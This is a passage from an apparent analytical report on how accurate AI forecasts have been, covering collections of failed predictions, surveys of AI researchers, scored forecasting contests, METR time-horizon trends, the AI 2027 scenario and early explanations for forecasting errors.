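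Whose code one counts matters just as much. If companies like Anthropic produced 5% of the world's code and AI wrote 90% of it, while AI wrote 30% of everyone else's, the overall share would be 33%. Amodei said "the code", without limiting it to his own company, so the natural reading is that he meant everyone's code, and on that reading the forecast failed. For Anthropic's merged code, the forecast was at least eight months too early. Still, a prediction that AI would write no more than 30% of Anthropic's merged code by the following spring would have been further from the truth than his.

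### What case histories cannot show

Only two of Keenable's 44 failed predictions were too pessimistic, but the collection doesn't show whether most AI forecasts are too optimistic. It includes only predictions by notable people that missed a deadline, so it leaves out every success and every denial that had no date, such as LeCun's. Nobody knows how many predictions were made in total, so the 44 failures could come from 50 forecasts or from 5,000.

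People also quote predictions without their conditions. In a shorter list, Keenable notes that Alan Turing's 1950 forecast depended on memory capacity. Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would convince 30% of average questioners that they were human after five minutes of conversation. Ordinary home computers had that much memory by about 2000, so he was right about the hardware, but no program of the time could hold such a conversation. Even Armstrong and colleagues shorten the forecast to a 30% pass rate by 2000, leaving out the memory capacity and the five-minute conversation.

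People's recollections of predictions can also be wrong. A critic on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page recalls laughing at the chess prediction because he knew too much about the game, but he wrongly dates Simon's speech to 1956.

Modest predictions that come true seldom become famous. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected a long period in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. Most people who use a computer at work would recognise this, yet histories of AI forecasting rarely mention it. Minsky told Web of Stories about a similar success, from a 1960s conversation about the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He recalled saying that by 2001 computers would speak in very good voices but probably not understand much of what they were saying. He was right, but the evidence that he made this prediction is his own memory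 of it decades later.

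## Collections of predictions and surveys of researchers

Famous predictions are a poor guide to how accurate forecasters are in general. A fairer sample requires collecting predictions regardless of how they turned out, or asking everyone in a defined group the same question.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint when forecasters gave a range, and the year by which they gave AI a 50% chance of arriving when they named one. He used dates given only for partial or superintelligent AI without correcting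 them. Reducing predictions to single years makes them comparable but hides how unsure the forecasters were. John McCarthy's "four to 400 years", for example, would become a prediction of 202 years.

The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. Experts placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39%). If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next 50 years, any ten-year span would have contained about 20% of them. Armstrong and Sotala treat the cluster as weak evidence that experts favour dates in this range. They found no support for the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

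Their best-known conclusion was that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and also like 15 predictions that had already failed. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence against the expert predictions than it seems. A forecast of AI "in 20 years" was wrong in 1960 but could have been right in 2010, even though both forecasts place AI equally far ahead.

The comparison with non-experts has a worse problem, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out in 2016. The published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. They agreed that this was a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it found that people working specifically on AGI expected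 it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did. The correction doesn't affect the cluster, because 34 of the 95 predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead regardless of how the forecasters are classified.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) compares the predictions of experts and non-experts. The non-experts expected machines to reach a high level of intelligence about two decades earlier than the experts did, though nobody can yet say which group's predictions are better.

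### How common the early optimism was

Collected forecasts are also not fully independent of each other. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of a similar collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Members of a close-knit circle read and persuade each other, so 20 of their forecasts may contain little more information than two or three.

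After reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions, Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some early researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. After about 1973, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had seen the first predictions fail.

The oldest survey he found supports this picture. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were. If no such computer existed by 2022, nearly three fifths of them were too optimistic, while the 42% who said more than 50 years have not been proved wrong. Almost three quarters expected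 it to take more than 20 years, rejecting the kind of early date that Minsky and Simon had made famous.

### Whom the surveyors asked

Later surveys produced different dates partly because they reached different people. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the typical respondent saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. They defined this as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of their 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. People who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to attend such a conference, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports that the conference group tended to give earlier dates.

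In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, tried to correct this by asking 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) about superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed the best human minds in almost every field. Eighty replied, including Hinton and Brooks. None expected superintelligence within ten years, about two thirds expected it in more than 25 years, and a quarter said it would never come. This does not necessarily contradict Müller and Bostrom's result, because someone who expected human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence some time later would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

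### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts writes to every author it can contact who recently published at certain leading machine-learning venues, rather than choosing experts by hand. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and five conferences and a journal from 2023. It defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom's survey did, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

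*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey. The second, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), used almost all of the same questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third, which was much larger. The organisers carried out the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, they wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake.

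| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Each of these dates is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, not simply the middle answer. Each respondent gives three points, for example the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The analysts fit a curve to these points to get that person's probability for every year, and then average everyone's curves. Suppose three people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%. Their average is 50%, so the survey's date is 2047, although two of the three gave probabilities far from 50%.

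AI Impacts notes that individual answers to its 2023 survey varied a great deal. The margin of error around the average forecast was narrower than in 2022, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* attributes this to the larger sample rather than to greater agreement. The average forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The predicted date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the October 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT during those months, but the addition of four more venues makes it harder to tell how much researchers changed their minds. Only surveying the same people again can measure that. In 2019 another team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that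 this group was small and the change was not statistically significant. New respondents in 2019 gave roughly the same dates as the 2016 sample.

### One event with two dates

In each AI Impacts survey, the organisers asked some respondents, chosen at random, about occupations instead of tasks. These respondents estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the resulting date was 2116, 69 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

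The two answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents got one question or the other at random, so the gap can't come from asking a more cautious group about occupations.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents thought the world would have such machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations". Such a delay wouldn't explain the gap, because the question was about when machines would be able to do the work, not when employers would replace their workers. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the 2024 survey are not sure what causes the gap. One possible reason is that people who got the occupation question considered particular jobs first, including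 one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons, for example, may lead someone to give a later date than thinking about "tasks" would.

The 2023 forecasts for when machines will be able to do everything were 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, so they can't both be nearly right. Even if the true date is halfway between them, around 2081, both are wrong by about 35 years. The wording of the question changed the forecast much more than the arrival of ChatGPT did.

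How respondents express their uncertainty has a smaller effect. Some name the year by which they see a given chance that the machines will exist, while others state the chance that the machines will exist by a given year. People who state chances tend to give later forecasts. AI Impacts asks both versions of the question and combines the answers, so its headline date also depends partly on that choice.

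### Milestones that machines have since reached

The 2016 respondents also dated 32 narrower milestones, and some of these dates can now be compared with what happened.

| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do so in 2021 |
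| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT could do so by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | In November 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best student got 90 |

The forecast for poker was close, those for code and essays were about three years too late, and the one for mathematics was too late by a quarter of a century. But the table includes only milestones that machines have reached. It leaves out laundry, for example, which the same researchers gave a robot an even chance of folding as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. No robot could do it by then. Forecasts of AGI have the opposite problem, because so far only those that were too early can have been proved wrong.

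The fairest test would include all 32 milestones. The respondents expected 20 of them within ten years, so the deadline for those passed in 2026. A judge would still have to decide, for example, whether beating professionals in a laboratory match counts as winning the World Series of Poker. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for most of the milestones moved earlier, some substantially.

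### The researchers who did not answer

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply, and their opinions may differ from those of the people who did. A reader raised this objection to the 2023 survey under a post by Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, arguing that researchers who are not worried about AI may not have bothered to open the survey.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the organisers paid participants, and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. She also reports that people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, 5%. A worried minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the survey's answers about risk.

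These checks reveal less about the dates, because someone can expect AGI soon without worrying about it, and vice versa. The best evidence on dates concerns where people studied. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did, so a sample with the right share of them would have given a somewhat earlier date. In the first survey, respondents from Asia also expected such machines sooner, in 30 years compared with 74 for those from North America.

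Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented in the 2024 survey, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its participants. If their views resemble those of Amodei and Altman, including more of them would make the survey's forecast date earlier. The survey also does not show how far researchers differ from equally informed people who chose another career, and a higher response rate would not change that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of the field may contain too many people who are optimistic about its potential.

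Even if everyone had replied, the surveys would be evidence of what researchers believe, not of when AGI will arrive. They show very wide disagreement and, since 2022, a shift towards earlier dates too large to be explained by sampling error. This doesn't establish whether the newer dates are more accurate. The team behind the 2023 survey said that expert predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", according to Gizmodo. Researchers who predict a date in the 2040s won't soon find out if they were wrong, but panels such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also answer questions whose outcomes will be known within a few years.

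### What researchers think is missing

Few surveys ask how AGI will come about. In March 2025 the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

A smaller poll from October 2026 suggests that opinion is still divided. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers, and 52.4% replied that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. The 52.4% is not directly comparable with the 76% in the earlier survey, because the samples are different and "current methods" in 2026 include much more than making models larger. A researcher could consistently doubt that scaling is enough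 but believe that a suitable combination of existing techniques will be.

Some respondents to the poll thought a breakthrough was necessary but still didn't expect a long wait for AGI. Of all respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. That is 68 of the 103 respondents, and 54 said a breakthrough was necessary, so at least 19 people were in both groups. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much easier standard to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than any worker. That alone could account for much of the difference from the dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

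Neither survey measured how many researchers have world models in mind. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is necessary may agree with LeCun, or may be thinking of long-term memory, Marcus's built-in symbols or an idea nobody has had yet. To measure support for the route claim, a survey would have to define explicit world models and language models clearly enough for respondents to classify a system that combines them.

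## Forecasts that were scored against results

Most dates that researchers give in surveys are decades away. A forecast can be scored much sooner if it has a stated probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. Many public track records don't include probabilities. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because these predictions had no stated probabilities, the count does not show whether they were well calibrated.

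### Four benchmarks and a record set on the last day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, used the forecasting company Hypermind to run a contest on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of each of the next four years. They gave a probability distribution for each date and competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

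| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the four results the crowd forecast were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss two or more intervals only about 5% of the time.

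The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google's model Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and the result came out on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. But the crowd had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, which may have made the crowd look more certain than it was. Those limits don't explain the forecast from Samotsvety, a team with a strong record. Steinhardt paid the team about $2,500 for a separate estimate without the limits, and 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

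Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the MATH result, 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was close on both. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while Hypermind's crowd again gave almost no probability to the MMLU score that OpenAI's GPT-4 reached. He concluded from these two questions, which he scored himself, that experts can forecast benchmarks well if they make the effort to write down numbers.

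The rules also affected the outcome. The paper that set the MATH record also included a method that scored about 10 points higher, but Steinhardt had to exclude it because it was trained on data the rules did not allow. In August another system reached 84.3% by running code, which the rules also excluded. Either 70% or 80% could be called the state of the art that summer, a difference of about half the year's progress.

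### A disagreement over a mathematics olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagree about how abruptly AI will advance. In November 2021 they looked for an event on which their forecasts differed, and settled on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. Christiano put the probability of this happening by the 2025 contest at 8% or less, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

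Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If AI won, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit of evidence. If it did not, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano conceded. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, with a Brier score of 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85, but a forecast of 50% would have scored much better than either, at 0.25. A play-money market on the question stood at 58% in early 2022, which would have scored 0.18, but a trader who thought this far too high bet it down to 40%.

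Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of these contests. He defined this as problem 6, but problem 3 would count instead in certain cases, such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's system reached silver-medal level. It solved problem 6, which only five students had solved, but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and both companies' systems failed to solve it. Christiano's forecast was therefore correct, but it would have been wrong under a looser rule that always used problem 6 and ignored the time limit.

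Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He also warned that the question tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biology, and others were superforecasters, who had excelled at predicting political and economic events in earlier tournaments. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on the AI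 tests.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raise scores on all four tests, so the four outcomes in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' forecasts a chance of about 1 in 32,000.

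The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

The experts were more accurate on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

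The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One forecast still to be scored is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

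If forecasters underestimated benchmark scores because they didn't take AI seriously enough, people who expect AGI soon should have done better. The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly its own readers, about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, compares their median forecasts with the results.

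| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
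| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021, with two almost exact and one too high. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so the results do not favour either view of AGI.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date, but that does not explain the whole error. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The more optimistic respondents would have tripled that to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

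Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A question about persuasion could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

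The Forecasting Research Institute now puts similar questions to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best score any model would reach in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

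But the test set had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two correct answers and 33% means five. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time on average would still get five or more right in about one test in 20. Since the question counts the best score from any model, chance alone could produce a score that high more often than that. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved two problems that no AI system had solved before.

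### Extending METR's trend

Since simple extrapolation did well in the 2022 tournament, it might also work for AI. The best-known trend comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, and *k* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *k* is 0.84, and the curve gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and 36% on a 32-hour task. These times measure human work, not how long the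 model runs.

METR then plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated a doubling time of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

The forecast depends heavily on the year in which the trend line starts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending the slow trend one year from there gives 19 hours, and extending the fast one gives 91 hours. A line that starts in 2019 uses more models but assumes that progress has kept the same pace throughout, while one that starts in 2024 could reflect a brief spurt rather than a lasting change.

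The results for the next two models were closer to the fast trend. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the two lines predict about 7 and 9 hours, and METR measured about 12. For the end of March, the month in which METR evaluated Mythos Preview, they predict about 8 and 14 hours, and METR reported 16 or more. In March METR also corrected its calculations, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. The lines above start from the uncorrected 320 minutes, so their predictions are, if anything, too high. This test covers only two models, both from the same company.

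METR can hardly use the chart to test the trend any further. To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it completes. It has few tasks that take people longer than 16 hours, so the result for a very capable model depends on a handful of attempts. METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to write them, and skilled people have to spend days doing them.

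The 80% horizon is shorter and so easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about it between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about 216 days, which is slower than even METR's long-run trend. On 8 May METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts'. The median expert did not expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030. If the horizon doubled every four months, which is close to several estimates from 2026, it would grow from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours in less than six months.

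Extrapolation has also worked for a broader measure. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score. It stood at 154 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 166 by early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

A trend gives a good forecast only if the forecaster measures its rate correctly. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the forum post *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she predicted spending and hardware prices well but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to about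 a 4-fold improvement, and 200% a year to about a 243-fold improvement.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that ran ahead

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, AI companies automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its writers considered this timeline faster than the median of their own forecasts and did not give probabilities for the individual steps, so the scenario has no Brier score. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead estimates the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace.

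The overall figure for 2025 was about 65%. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but they reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June, which happened in October. The group concluded that AI was speeding up research at the companies less than the scenario assumed. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

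These grades depend on some debatable choices. The time horizon for coding was at 104% of the expected pace when measured against one of the group's projections, but at 66% when measured against the graph it originally published, which contained an error. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives an overall figure of 75%, while grouping them by subject first gives 65%. The group prefers 65% because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress. This choice makes the scenario look less accurate, so there is little reason to suspect the group of flattering itself.

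At 65% of the pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group's own forecasts moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier by August 2026, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The scenario's figures for 2026 have so far been wrong in the same directions, too low for revenue and too high for valuation. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, but in September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

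Other forecasts also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI gave a 60% chance that one of the company's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. No model solved one that year. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades the long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It marks as wrong his expectation that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. It leaves open his best-known forecast, AGI by 2027.

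### A date that keeps moving

In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was April 2027. By 26 July 2026, with about 1,800 forecasters, the median had moved to 23 August 2028, although models had become much better at almost every benchmark in between.

Some of this delay is to be expected simply because the event has not happened yet. If people think an event is equally likely in every month to come, their median date moves one month later for each month that passes without it. That would account for 11 months of the 16-month shift. The other five months reflect a longer expected wait, which grew from about 20 months to 25. The forecasters may have decided that progress was slower than they had thought, or the mix of people answering may have changed. Forecasters may also have become more doubtful that the question's formal requirements would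 be met, because a single system has to pass all four tests and somebody has to run them in the required form.

The shift does not yet show that anyone was wrong. If a system passes the tests in early 2027, the crowd's 2025 forecast will have been right and its 2026 forecast too late. In July 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus's stricter question on general AI was October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks when more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists, instead of using a fixed list of tests. The median expert gives this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, expects it in 2050. Only opinion can settle such a question, which makes it easy to misread. The institute had to correct its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, because it had misreported a question whose answer depended on what the panellists would later think.

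### Benchmarks and the wider world

In these contests, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores more often than they overestimated them. The largest errors were on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad. Exceptions include the altered pictures in Steinhardt's contest and SWE-bench Verified, where the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* both predicted scores that were too high. One reader of Steinhardt's results cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions about AI, which had found weak evidence that the community overestimated progress.

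Forecast errors on benchmarks were smaller in 2025 than in 2022, but this doesn't show that forecasters had improved. AI Digest's readers followed the field closely, whereas many of Hypermind's forecasters were generalists, and the two groups answered different questions.

Forecasters have tended to predict AI's effects outside benchmarks too early, but there is less scored evidence for this. It includes forecasts of public concern, OpenAI's valuation and the speed-up of AI research. The clearest cases, such as the forecasts of Ford's driverless taxis and Musk's million robotaxis, gave no probabilities. Revenue is a large exception, since it grew faster than even people who expected AGI within a few years had predicted. The ratings for weapons risk also rose sooner than most respondents thought likely.

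The scored forecasts cover about a dozen tests of ability and a smaller number of revenues, valuations and ratings. The number of independent cases is even lower, because MATH and MMLU each appear in several contests and a few advances, such as Minerva and GPT-4, account for many of the surprises.

Almost none of the questions concern world models. One that comes close is in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's mid-year check of their own predictions. It gives a 20% chance that an AI agent will learn the card game *Slay the Spire 2* as well as a top player does in 50 hours, without having studied guides or received special software for the game. By mid-year, no agent was known to have done so.

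## Explanations for the errors, tested against the record

Researchers have proposed psychological, institutional and definitional reasons why people misjudge the pace of AI. Depending on which explanation is right, forecasts in the record should be too early, too late or merely scattered, and the errors should be larger for some tasks than for others.

### Early success taken for a first step

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed journalists a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, one every six or seven seconds. The program contained only 250 words and six rules of grammar. According to Asia Times, the press covered the demonstration widely, and American defence institutions paid for much of the early work on machine translation. Léon Dostert, who led the project, thought computers might be translating in important fields within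 three to five years. In 1966, a government committee still saw no prospect of useful machine translation.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of optimism the "first-step fallacy". It assumes that narrow successes lie on a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compares it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same assumption in descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards something more general.

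If this fallacy causes the errors, the predicted dates should be too early, especially in forecasts made just after an impressive demonstration. The early record fits this pattern. Simon and Newell already had a program that proved theorems when they predicted machines that could handle the same range of problems as the human mind, and cars could already steer themselves on some roads when Ford and Musk promised driverless taxis.

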